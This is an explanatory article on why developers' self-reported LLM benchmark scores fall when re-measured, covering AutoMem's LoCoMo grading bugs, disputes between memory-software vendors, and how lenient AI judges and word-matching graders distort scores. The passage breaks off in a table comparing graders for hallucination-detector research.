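# Why the self-reported scores of LLM systems fall when they are measured again, and how to audit them

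## What does a self-reported score claim, and what can change when it is measured again?

Developers of software built on large language models (LLMs) usually publish test scores for it. A typical score is the percentage of questions on a public test that the software answered correctly. Often the developer also chose the test, ran it and marked the answers. The score often falls, and occasionally rises, when someone marks the same answers more strictly, has subject experts mark them, or gives the same software new questions. What the change means depends on how the original score was produced.

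Tests rarely measure a language model alone. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) separates what training puts into a model from what developers add while it is answering, such as tools and retrieval, which looks up documents and gives them to the model. An *LLM system* is the model together with its prompts, retrieval, memory, tools and the code around them. The *reported score* is the figure a developer publishes for its own LLM system. The *gap* is the reported score minus the re-measured score, in percentage points. If 90% becomes 84%, the gap is 6 points; if it becomes 93%, the gap is −3.

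AutoMem is a good first case because its developer corrected his own score and left most of the records public. It is an open-source program that gives AI assistants long-term memory by storing information from past conversations and retrieving it when a new question comes in. On December 2, 2025, the developer, Jack Arturo, announced in *AI Memory That Actually Learns* that AutoMem had scored 90.53% on the LoCoMo test, ahead of every rival. Three months later, he wrote in *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)* that the score was wrong because his grading code had two bugs.

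*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo to test memory over conversations of up to 35 sessions. Two language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, write the conversations, and human annotators edit them for consistency. Arturo incorrectly calls them "real conversations". The public question set covers ten conversations. *AMA* (2026), a paper on another memory system, counts 1,540 questions in four categories: 841 that need one fact from the conversation (single-hop), 282 that need several facts together (multi-hop), 321 about time, and 96 that also need general knowledge (open-domain). Another 446 adversarial questions, which try to mislead the system, bring the total to 1,986. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) leaves the adversarial questions out of its main comparison, so a "LoCoMo score" can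 cover either 1,540 or 1,986 questions.

### The parts of a score

Four things went into the 90.53%: the questions, the answer key, the grader, and the rule that turns verdicts into one number.

Ideally, a test uses a *held-out set*, meaning questions that nobody has used to build or tune the system or to tune its grader. LoCoMo was no longer fully held out for AutoMem, because Arturo had been running it since October 2025 and "iterating on the results". This is a milder problem than *leakage*, where test questions or answers reach the system before or during the test. (Leakage through training data is also called contamination.) Still, a developer who keeps whichever changes raise the score on the same 1,986 questions will probably end up with a score that is somewhat too high.

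The *answer key* is the set of reference answers that a grader compares a system's answers with. Keys contain mistakes, and Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* documents those in LoCoMo's key. Keys can also be incomplete. Many of LoCoMo's adversarial questions have no reference answer, only a field containing the misleading answer.

The *grader* is whatever decides whether an answer is right. It can be string matching, software tests, a person, or a language model, which is then called an *AI judge*. Graders are usually checked against *expert labels*, which are verdicts on answers by people qualified in the subject. For LoCoMo's first four categories, AutoMem's grader is code that checks whether the words or date of the reference answer appear in the memories the program has retrieved, so no language model has to write an answer.

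The headline score also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Arturo divided the number of right answers by the number of questions, which gave 90.5%. Under this rule, the 841 questions in the largest category count for nearly nine times as much as the 96 in the smallest. The five category scores he announced in December were 100%, 95.84%, 85.05%, 79.79% and 50%, and their unweighted average is 82.1%. Both figures are calculated correctly from the same verdicts.

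A reported score means only that one grader accepted that share of the answers one version of an LLM system gave to one set of questions. Readers tend to infer something broader, for instance that a system scoring 90% remembers nine things out of ten.

### Wrong verdicts

A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the grader counts as right. A *false rejection* is a right answer that it counts as wrong. Let p be the share of answers that really are right, a the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

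score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the grader rejects 5% of the right ones and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 665 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 69.5%. The true score is 70%, so the total is only half a point off even though 65 verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that a grader works. Somebody has to check the individual verdicts, or at least the results for each category.

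*Metric recalibration* means adjusting the scoring so that the result agrees better with a trusted standard, usually expert labels. It is different from calibrating a model's stated confidence. A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its answers are right when it states 80% confidence. A model that states 90% confidence on a hundred answers and gets 70 right is overconfident. It can be trained to state 70% instead, but its score stays at 70%. Metric recalibration changes how many answers are counted as right, without changing the answers or the model's confidence in them.

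### Three reasons for a fall

A score can fall when it is measured again because someone has removed a measurement error. The questions and the standard for a correct answer stay the same, but some of the original verdicts were wrong by that standard. For example, the grader may have given full marks to answers without checking them against anything, which is clearly not a valid way to measure memory.

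The standard of success can also change. AutoMem's *Benchmarks for agent memory under pressure* (2026) reports two scores from a single run on a second memory test, LongMemEval. The needed evidence was among the program's top five results for 485 of 500 questions, or 97%. A language model then wrote the answers, and an AI judge accepted 435 of them, or 87%. For 54 of the 65 wrong answers, the model had been given the right past session. If a developer reported the 97% and an auditor reported the 87%, both figures could be correct despite the ten-point gap, because the first measures finding the evidence and the second measures using it to answer.

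A score can also fall because the questions became harder. A system may score 90% on short conversations and 80% on long ones, with the same grader and the same standard. Here too, both scores are correct for the questions they came from, but the 90% does not extend to long conversations.

Of the three, only the removal of an error shows that the old number was wrong on its own terms. None of the three means that the system got worse, because the system is the same in all of them. Showing a decline would require running an old and a new version on the same questions with the same grader.

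Real corrections tend to mix the three, and it is not always obvious where one stops. If a developer finds that the verdicts on one category are worthless and drops the category, that removes an error but also changes the set of questions, so the new score doesn't cover that category.

### AutoMem's correction

The first bug affected questions about time. The code looked for a date in the question and compared it with the dates of the stored memories, but the date that answers "When did X happen?" is in the reference answer, not the question. The grader therefore rejected most right answers. On the two conversations Arturo uses for quick tests, AutoMem scored 14 of 63 on time questions before the fix (22.2%) and 58 of 63 after it (92.06%). If the new verdicts are correct, at least 44 of the old ones were false rejections. But the new verdicts may be wrong, because the repaired code accepts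 dates that are a day off, and Arturo mentions no check against expert labels.

The second bug raised scores instead. When the key had no reference answer, the code searched the text for an empty string, which every text contains, so the question always passed. A few adversarial questions do have a short reference answer such as "no", but the code found it inside words like "know". As a result, the adversarial category scored 100%.

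Arturo published the repair under his user name, as jack-arturo (2026), in *fix(benchmarks): correct evaluator bugs, add agent guidelines, establish honest baseline*. He made the two changes one after the other, so their effects are easy to separate. The old code counted 234 of the small set's 304 questions as right, or 76.97%. Fixing the time bug raised that to 279, or 91.78%. Removing the 71 adversarial questions then lowered the score to 208 of 233, or 89.27%. The two bugs had partly offset each other. On the four properly keyed categories, the old code had counted only 163 of 233 as right, or 70%, and the 71 free points raised the overall score to 77%.

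The 89.27% became AutoMem's new headline score, and Arturo compared it with the 88.24% of a rival memory system, CORE. He wrote that AutoMem was ahead by about one point "on comparable categories". The categories do match, since CORE's 1,540 questions are LoCoMo without the adversarial part, but CORE's score covers all ten conversations and AutoMem's covers only two. AutoMem's score comes from 233 questions, so a one-point lead amounts to between two and three questions. The standard error of that score is about two points, even if one treats questions from the same conversation as independent.

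We can calculate a better figure for the comparison from the same post. On the full set, with GPT-4o judging the adversarial questions, AutoMem answered 1,739 of 1,986 questions correctly, including 427 of the 446 adversarial ones. Excluding the adversarial questions leaves 1,312 of 1,540, or 85.2%, which is three points behind CORE on the same four categories and ten conversations.

| Run | Questions | Right | Score |
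|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMem, December 2025, five categories | 1,986 | 1,798 | 90.53% |
| The same run without the adversarial category | 1,540 | 1,352 | 87.8% |
| AutoMem, March 2026, two conversations, four categories | 233 | 208 | 89.27% |
| AutoMem, March 2026, ten conversations, five categories | 1,986 | 1,739 | 87.56% |
| The same run without the adversarial category | 1,540 | 1,312 | 85.2% |
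| CORE, ten conversations, four categories | 1,540 | about 1,359 | 88.24% |

AutoMem scored higher on the two conversations than on the full set, evidently because the other eight conversations were harder for it. If its score on the two was the same in both runs, it scored 1,104 of 1,307, or 84.5%, on the other eight. The mix of categories doesn't explain the difference, because applying its category scores from the small set to the full set's mix would still give 89.2%.

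Even the 85.2% is not directly comparable with CORE's score, because the standards of success probably differ. Days after the December announcement, Arturo, writing as jack-arturo (2025), built an adapter for running CORE's own evaluation on AutoMem. CORE's evaluation has a language model write an answer from the retrieved text and then marks that answer correct or wrong, whereas AutoMem's usual grader checks only the retrieved text. In the same notes he wrote of "closing the gap with CORE", which seems inconsistent with the claim to have beaten it.

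The old 90.53% is harder to explain than the correction suggests. Arturo attributes it to the free category, and he describes the 22.2% on time questions as though it came from the same period of testing. The 22.2% can't have been part of that score, because about 250 of the 321 time questions would have been wrong, and even if every other answer was right, the system would have scored only 87.4%. The December announcement lists 85.05% for time questions, and its five percentages convert to 446 + 806 + 273 + 225 + 48 = 1,798 correct answers, which is the announced 90.53% of 1,986. The 22.2% comes from the small set in March, where the total was 76.97%.

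The full-set score fell by 59 answers, from 1,798 in December to 1,739. The adversarial category lost 19 of these, going from 446 to 427. Although the old code had accepted every wrong answer in that category, correcting this lowered the total by only about one point, because GPT-4o found so few wrong answers there. (An AI judge makes mistakes of its own, so 19 is an estimate.) The other 40 answers were lost in the four categories that had a key, and repairing a bug that caused false rejections should not lower those scores. Even in December, AutoMem scored 87.8% on these four categories, already below CORE.

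A reader cannot work this out from the post alone. It has no category breakdown for the old run and only the adversarial count for the new full run, so a reader can't tell which categories lost the 40 answers. Arturo also doesn't explain what else had changed since December. The March runs used Voyage 4, an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. The December instructions asked for an OpenAI key for that purpose. The matching code may have changed too. Some of the fall could therefore be due to a weaker system.

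AutoMem also mislabels its question categories, though this doesn't affect the total score. It labels 841 questions "open domain", 282 "single-hop" and 96 "multi-hop", while *AMA* gives those sizes to single-hop, multi-hop and open-domain questions respectively. CORE's published category scores are fairly strong evidence that the labels in *AMA* are right. Weighted by the sizes in *AMA*, they average 88.0%, close to CORE's reported total, but weighted by AutoMem's they average only 79.1%. The wrong labels can mislead anybody who uses the categories to decide what to fix. Arturo singled out "multi-hop reasoning", at 46.15%, as the main weakness and planned three improvements for connecting memories, but the 13 questions behind that figure in the small set mostly test general knowledge.

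In May 2026 AutoMem edited the post, removing the comparison with CORE and marking the remaining figures as historical. On its newer results page, it presents the scores as a claim about reproducibility and no longer as a record. The full-set score there is 84.74% (1,683 of 1,986), from a run that used a dated version of the AI judge so that others can repeat it. Without the adversarial category, the score is 81.6% (1,257 of 1,540), another 55 correct answers fewer than in March. The change of judge cannot explain this drop, because AutoMem still grades those four categories by matching words and dates. Either the matching code became stricter or the program retrieved less of what it needed. Running the March version again with the May grader would show which.

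## How far can a lenient AI judge raise a score?

AutoMem scores answers by matching words and dates, but CORE and two other developers of memory software, Mem0 and Zep, use an AI judge to compare answers with LoCoMo's answer key. An AI judge can accept a right answer that is worded differently from the key, which string matching often can't, but it can also accept an answer that is only close to the right one.

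### What the LoCoMo judge lets through

Penfield Labs tested this on the 1,540 questions outside the adversarial category. For each question it generated a wrong answer on the right topic, and it gave these answers to GPT-4o mini with the prompts and settings of published LoCoMo evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. (No whole number out of 1,540 comes to 62.81%, so a few verdicts presumably went missing.)

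The judge accepted these answers because they were vague. Suppose a question asks in which month Ana's sister moved to Lisbon, and the system replies that the sister had been talking about a move abroad. The reply may contain nothing false, but it doesn't answer the question. When an answer contained a specific mistake, such as a wrong name or date, the judge caught it about 89% of the time. Weak memory systems tend to produce vague answers because they find the right conversation but fail to extract the detail.

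The answer key also contains errors, which Penfield Labs found in 99 of its 1,540 entries (6.4%). One entry identifies a car as a "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the speaker says only "this beauty" and the photo's caption mentions a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search text for the stock photo, which memory systems are not given. In another entry, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives the date of a Sunday. Twenty-four questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Penfield Labs estimates that a system that answered every question correctly would score at most about 93.6% if the judge followed the key strictly. A system can score higher if it repeats the key's mistakes or if the judge is lenient.

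According to its documentation, Penfield Labs' product gives AI assistants long-term memory, so the company competes with the systems whose scores it questions, but it offers its list of all 99 errors, its method and its scripts for others to check. Zep had also complained of wrong speakers and missing image details in LoCoMo, though Zep sells memory software too. A more serious limitation is that Penfield Labs' summary gives no figure for how often the same judge accepts *right* answers, and nobody can work out the effect on a score without one.

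### From acceptance rates to a score

Let t be the share of answers that really are right, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In these letters, the previous section's formula for wrong verdicts gives an expected score of

reported = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Suppose a system is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of right answers. If all the wrong answers are vague, f is 0.63 and the system scores 0.57 + 0.252, or 82.2%. If they all contain specific errors, f is 0.11 and it scores 61.4%. The scores differ by almost 21 points even though the judge and the number of right answers are the same. Real systems make both kinds of mistake. In this example, the score rises by about two points for every 10% of the wrong answers that are vague rather than specific.

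Let t be the system's true score, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and s the share of right answers it accepts. False acceptances raise the measured score by (1 − t) × f, and false rejections lower it by t × (1 − s). The two cancel when t = f / (f + 1 − s). With vague wrong answers, this break-even score is 92.6%, and the judge overstates the score of every system below it. With specific errors, the break-even score is about 69%, so the same judge would slightly understate the score of a system that is right 80% of the time.

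The judge can inflate a score most when t = 0. A system that knew only the topic of each question and answered every one vaguely would score about 63%. A LoCoMo score in the sixties from this judge could therefore, in principle, come from a system that remembers almost nothing, and somebody has to read the wrong answers to rule that out.

A lenient judge can also rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are vague, while system B is right 75% of the time and its wrong answers are specific. The judge would give A 82.2% and B 74.0%. A developer who keeps whichever prompt scores best could end up with a system like A without intending to fool the judge, because a prompt that encourages general statements when the system is unsure would raise the score.

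However, score differences smaller than 63 points can be meaningful, contrary to what Penfield Labs concludes. If two systems have the same s and f, the judge multiplies the true difference between them by s − f, here 0.32, so a reported lead of 3.2 points would correspond to a true lead of 10. The comparison fails when s or f differs between the systems, as with A and B.

### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

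Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, compared their company's memory software with rival approaches on the LoCoMo benchmark. The rival Zep scored 65.99%, and the best version of Mem0 scored about 68%. The model scored about 73% when it was given the entire conversation and no memory software.

Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that its software scores 75.14% when set up properly. According to Zep, Mem0 had assigned both speakers the role of "user", so the software probably treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. Zep also says Mem0 had put each message's timestamp in the message text instead of the dedicated field. If so, the 65.99% was too low because of how Mem0 ran the system, and correcting the judge would not fix that.

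Zep claims a 10% relative lead over Mem0, which is about seven points. It reports its score as 75.14 ± 0.17. With 1,540 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.1 points, so the 0.17 probably describes how much the score varies when Zep repeats the run on the same questions.

Zep notes in its article that an earlier version calculated the score incorrectly. According to Atlan's *Zep vs Mem0* (2026), a secondhand account from another software vendor, the earlier score was 84%, and Mem0 corrected it to 58.44%, alleging a mistake over the adversarial questions. The difference is about 394 answers out of 1,540. There are 446 adversarial questions, so the numbers would fit if Zep had counted its right answers to these questions but left the questions out of the total. This is only a reconstruction, and it doesn't explain how Zep then got from 58.44% to 75.14%.

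Both companies have since reported much higher scores. In April 2026 Mem0 reported 91.6% for itself and between 80.32% and 83% for Zep. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* now advertises 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0, with the same judge and the same prompts for the answering model. Zep's figures for Mem0 are identical to those Mem0 published in April, including the average of 6,956 tokens of retrieved text, so Zep probably copied them instead of running Mem0 itself.

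Mem0's own figure has meanwhile risen to 92.5%. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between published LoCoMo scores to differences in which model judges the answers, which model writes them, and whether the software re-sorts the retrieved passages before using them. It concludes that two laboratories can get different scores without either being wrong. This is reasonable, but it also means that a buyer can learn very little from a two-point lead between separately produced scores.

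The developer of another memory system, Hebb Mind, reports a score of 77.9% with a lenient judge and 73.8% with a strict one. Zep's 75.14% lies between the two, so the choice of judge alone can decide which system ranks higher.

Zep's 94.7% is also above the 93.6% ceiling. It amounts to about 1,458 accepted answers, but Penfield Labs counts only 1,441 correct entries in the answer key. Unless Zep used a repaired key, its judge accepted at least 17 answers to questions with a wrong entry. The score doesn't show whether these were right answers that the judge accepted despite the key or wrong answers that repeated the key's mistakes.

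### Undoing the bias

Anyone who knows s and f can solve the formula for t:

t = (reported − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example with vague mistakes, it gives (0.822 − 0.63) / 0.32 = 0.60, the true accuracy. Using the f for specific errors instead would give (0.822 − 0.11) / 0.84 = 0.848, which is further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected score.

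The published scores show how much depends on the unknown rates. The table corrects four of them under different assumptions about the judge.

| Reported score | s = 0.95, f = 0.11 | s = 0.95, f = 0.63 | s = 1, f = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep, run by Mem0, 2025: 65.99% | 65% | 9% | 8% |
| Zep, run by Zep, 2025: 75.14% | 76% | 38% | 33% |
| Mem0, 2026: 92.5% | 97% | 92% | 80% |
| Zep, 2026: 94.7% | nearly 100% | 99% | 86% |

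None of these figures is an estimate of what the systems really achieve, because neither company gives s and f for its judge. The true rates probably lie between the extremes, since few systems make only vague mistakes. The corrected 2025 scores depend almost entirely on f, but the 2026 ones also depend on s. Raising s from 0.95 to 1 lowers Mem0's corrected 2026 score by 12 points.

Correction also makes the result less certain. With 1,540 questions and a reported score of 82.2%, the standard error is just under one point. The correction divides this by 0.32, which roughly triples it to three points. Even if s and f are known exactly, the 95% confidence interval around 60% therefore runs from about 54% to 66%. If experts marked all 1,540 answers, the standard error would be 1.25 points.

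### Estimating the judge's error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates s and f from a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. The estimate of s is the share of right answers that the judge accepted, and the estimate of f is the share of wrong answers that it accepted. This set doesn't need to have the same proportion of right answers as the test, because s is estimated only from the right answers and f only from the wrong ones.

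The confidence interval then has to cover three sources of chance: the n test answers, the m₁ labeled right answers behind s, and the m₀ labeled wrong answers behind f. Writing R for the reported score, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ R(1 − R)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labels, and about two of each to the test results. This keeps the interval from being too narrow when there are few labels, for instance when the judge happens to get them all right.

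In the running example, which has a lenient judge, 100 labels of each kind give a standard error of 7.9 points, so the interval around 60% runs from about 45% to 75%. With a stricter judge, whose f is 0.11, the same 200 labels give a standard error of 2.6 points. If experts marked 200 randomly chosen test answers and nobody used the judge, the standard error would be 3.5 points. The correction is therefore worthwhile with the stricter judge, but with the lenient one the experts would get a more precise score by marking test answers directly.

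Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be before correcting its verdicts gives a better estimate than using the same number of expert labels alone. If the true score is 50% and the judge is equally good with right and wrong answers, it has to mark about 85% of each kind correctly. It has to be more accurate than that when the true score is higher or lower. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another test, AlpacaEval. In simulations with s at 0.9 and f at 0.3, the corrected interval contained the true score close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did.

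The labels need not be half right answers and half wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten of each, followed by a split in which

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/R − 1) × √( f / (1 − s) )

When f is 0.11, the rule gives 0.93 wrong answers for every right one, or nearly equal numbers. But it assumes a judge that is almost always right, so it gives the wrong ratio for a very lenient one. When f is 0.63, the rule gives a ratio of 0.77, or more right answers than wrong ones, whereas minimizing the variance directly gives about three wrong answers for every two right ones. Following the rule anyway adds only about a third of a point to the standard error here.

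Finding enough wrong answers is harder, because an expert has to mark the answers to identify which are wrong. If a system is right 92.5% of the time, the expert has to mark about 1,300 answers to find 100 wrong ones. Searching only among the answers that the judge rejected would make f far too low, because none of those are false acceptances.

### When the error rates move

The correction relies on the judge having the same s and f on the test as on the labeled answers. The difference between vague and specific mistakes is one reason to doubt this, and studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the rates can change with the system, the question and the prompt.

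Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two AI judges to compare Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, and checked the judges against the known right answers. In biology, Gemma 3's true score was 4.8 points higher, but both judges were much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than they were with Qwen 2.5's answers.

| Biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
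|---|---|---|
| s − f on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| s − f on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True lead of Gemma 3 | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Lead by raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Lead after one shared correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Lead after a separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. Correcting both models' scores with the same s and f made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. The confidence intervals for both comparisons lay entirely below zero, so a reader would have had no sign of the error. Estimating s and f separately for each model removed the false certainty but left intervals about 100 points wide or more, because the formula divides by a number close to zero for Gemma 3.

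Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the share of right answers among the answers people labeled, then adjusts that share by how much more or less often the judge accepts the unlabeled answers than the labeled ones. When the judge is poor, the method gives it little weight and so avoids dividing by a tiny number. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points.

In mathematics the judges were steadier, and the measured difference in s − f between the two models was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma 3 was ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction still put it 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge. When two systems are this close, checking that the error rates look alike isn't enough, and Fiedler recommends separate labels for each system.

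The rates also depend on whether the judge could have answered the question itself. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers and then marked the answers of six models. *No Free Labels* measured AI judges' agreement with these experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for full agreement. When GPT-4o had to pick the right one of two answers to questions it could not answer itself, using its own answers as the reference cut its agreement from 0.86 to 0.16. Reference answers written by the experts restored most of the agreement. A correction that applies s and f measured on easy questions to hard ones will probably overestimate how good the judge is.

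A reference answer helps a judge only if it is right. Among questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when the judge had the experts' references, 0.46 when it had none and 0.21 when it had references that Krumdick and colleagues had deliberately made wrong. A judge might therefore do better without the reference answers on LoCoMo's 99 faulty entries. The same researchers also found that 15 of 40 reference answers in the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a widely used test, were wrong or badly reasoned.

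The evidence that a grader's error rate changes with the prompt is suggestive but weaker. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, and used an automatic grader to flag answers that made claims about them. A flag counts against the model, so a false alarm makes the model look worse. The grader seemed good over 288 answers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916. But its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 in 38 answers) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 in 21) under another, though this variation between prompts could be chance.

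A second comparison by Crayton is firmer because it used the same 300 combinations of model and question under each prompt. According to the grader, models invented claims 9.3 points more often when told that they surely knew the answer than when asked neutrally to reconsider. According to the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. The reference labels came from another language model, not from experts, so the comparison shows that the amount of disagreement between two AI graders varies with the prompt, but it doesn't establish which grader was right.

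Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether an adjustment fitted to one kind of task, such as mathematics, works on another, such as summaries. Their judges gave each answer a probability of being right, and the adjustment changed those probabilities. The transferred adjustment had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a simpler adjustment fitted to 16 labeled answers from the new task. The result concerns stated probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and the two adjustments differed in method as well as data. It still suggests that a few labels from the new task can help more than an adjustment fitted to a different one.

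One remedy, which Lee and colleagues propose on their conference poster, is to divide answers by a property that affects the judge, such as length, estimate the error rates in each group, and average the corrected scores. For LoCoMo, the obvious property is vagueness. However, each group needs its own labels, and a group in which s and f are nearly equal would still be almost impossible to correct.

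### Favoritism and other biases

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) lists factors that earlier studies found to influence AI judges, including an answer's length, its position when the judge compares two answers, signs of authority, and whether the judge wrote the answer. Position matters little on LoCoMo, where the judge marks one answer at a time. When the judge compared two answers, Krumdick and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie.

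Favoritism towards a judge's own model or model family would be more damaging because it helps only some systems. Suppose a judge accepts 21% of wrong answers from its own family and 11% from everyone else. If two systems both have a true accuracy of 60%, the one related to the judge gains a four-point lead. Correcting both scores with the 11% rate would widen that lead to nearly five points, because the correction divides the error by 0.84.

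Fiedler's comparison offers a rough check on whether a judge scores models from its own family more leniently, because one of his judges, Gemma 4 31B, is related to Gemma 3. In biology this judge put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 11.5 points, and the unrelated Mistral judge put it behind by 12.7. In mathematics the figures were 3.8 and 4.6. The related judge's gaps were smaller by about one point, well within the margin of error, and both judges placed Gemma 3 lower than the true answers supported. This is only one pair of models, so we cannot infer from it how GPT-4o mini would mark answers written by another OpenAI model. To find out, an auditor could use expert labels to compare s and f for related and unrelated systems, or have a judge from an unrelated family mark the same answers again.

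A judge's ratings can also depend on what it sees besides the answer. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate identical answers with and without seeing the opinions of other participants in a discussion. Seeing the opinions changed the ratings, making the discussion's apparent effect larger for some judges and smaller for others. If a developer changes what the judge sees between two versions of a system, some of the difference in scores may therefore come from that change rather than from the system.

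### Testing a judge with known answers

Testing a judge on deliberately wrong answers is an easy way to find out whether it is lenient before experts mark any answers. In *Proposal*, Penfield suggests that a judge should be required to reject more than 95% of them. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 0.05) could add at most five points to a score, and at most two if the system is right 60% of the time. The LoCoMo judge would fail this test even on specific errors, because it caught only about 89% of them.

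The test doesn't need many answers. If a judge rejects all of 59 wrong answers of one kind, we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 5% of such answers. If it accepts one, the test needs 93 answers for the same confidence. Each kind of mistake needs its own count, because a judge that catches every wrong date and most vague replies could pass on average while still accepting too many vague replies.

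A test of a judge needs answers known to be right as much as answers known to be wrong, since a judge that rejected everything would pass a test made only of wrong ones. Judges tested by Guerra and colleagues rated known right answers 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time without the answer key, and 97.5% of the time with it. If a rating of 4 or higher counts as acceptance, a system that is right 60% of the time would lose 16 points to false rejections without the key and 1.5 with it.

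The f for a correction has to come from expert labels on the system's own answers, because constructed mistakes reflect somebody's guess about how systems fail. A real system may give far fewer vague answers than Penfield Labs' set contains, or make mistakes that nobody thought to construct. A developer who rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge passes should also set aside some of the wrong answers for a final test, or the judge may catch only the mistakes that shaped its prompt.

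## What happens when word matching is replaced by judgements of correctness?

On LoCoMo, the AI judge accepts too many wrong answers. AI judges have also replaced older graders that had the opposite fault. Those graders count the words an answer shares with the answer key, so they reject many right answers. The switch matters a good deal in research on *hallucination detectors*. A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true, and a detector estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong without seeing the answer key. Researchers score a detector against a grader's labels of right and wrong answers, so the grader's mistakes affect the detector's score.

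### From shared words to a label

ROUGE-L, a measure that comes from research on summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, with or without other words in between. If that series has m words, the answer n and the reference k, the usual version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2m / (n + k)

A word-matching score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. A cut-off then turns the score into a label. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3, and later studies of hallucination detectors treated all other answers as hallucinations.

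Suppose a question asks how long a tunnel is, and the reference answer is "12 kilometers". The wrong answer "11 kilometers" shares one word with the reference, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5, and passes. The right answer "It is 12 km from end to end" also shares one word, but it has eight words, so it scores 2/10, or 0.2, and counts as a hallucination.

Length alone can decide the label. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of six or more words fails, because its score is at most 2/7, which is below the 0.3 threshold. More generally, an answer that contains the whole reference fails if it is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference.

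The rule suited the models of its time. *Semantic Uncertainty* compared the rule's labels with human verdicts on 200 answers each from CoQA and TriviaQA, and the labels were right for 89% of the CoQA answers and 96% of the TriviaQA answers. The model, OPT, was not trained as a chat assistant, and its TriviaQA prompt included ten examples with very short answers. Chat models often reply in full sentences. A 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used word overlap only for short phrases. It used GPT-4 to grade sentences, because their overlap with a short reference was "invariably too small".

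### Scoring a detector

The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinations scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucination has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

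*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows how a grader's wrong labels affect a detector's AUROC. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If the same property, such as length, influences both the grader and the detector, the AUROC can come out too high or too low, and testing on more questions won't correct this error.

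### Six detectors measured again

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored six detectors with ROUGE-L labels and again with labels from an AI judge, GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. One detector, perplexity, rises when the model gave its own words low probabilities. Length-normalized entropy (LN-Entropy) and semantic entropy use ten answers to the same question, and semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal activations.

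To find out which grader to trust, the researchers had three unpaid friends and acquaintances label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The labelers were not experts, but they agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.80). The table compares each grader with their consensus. Precision is the share of answers the grader marked wrong that the labelers also judged wrong, and recall is the share of answers the labelers judged wrong that the grader also marked wrong.

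| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |
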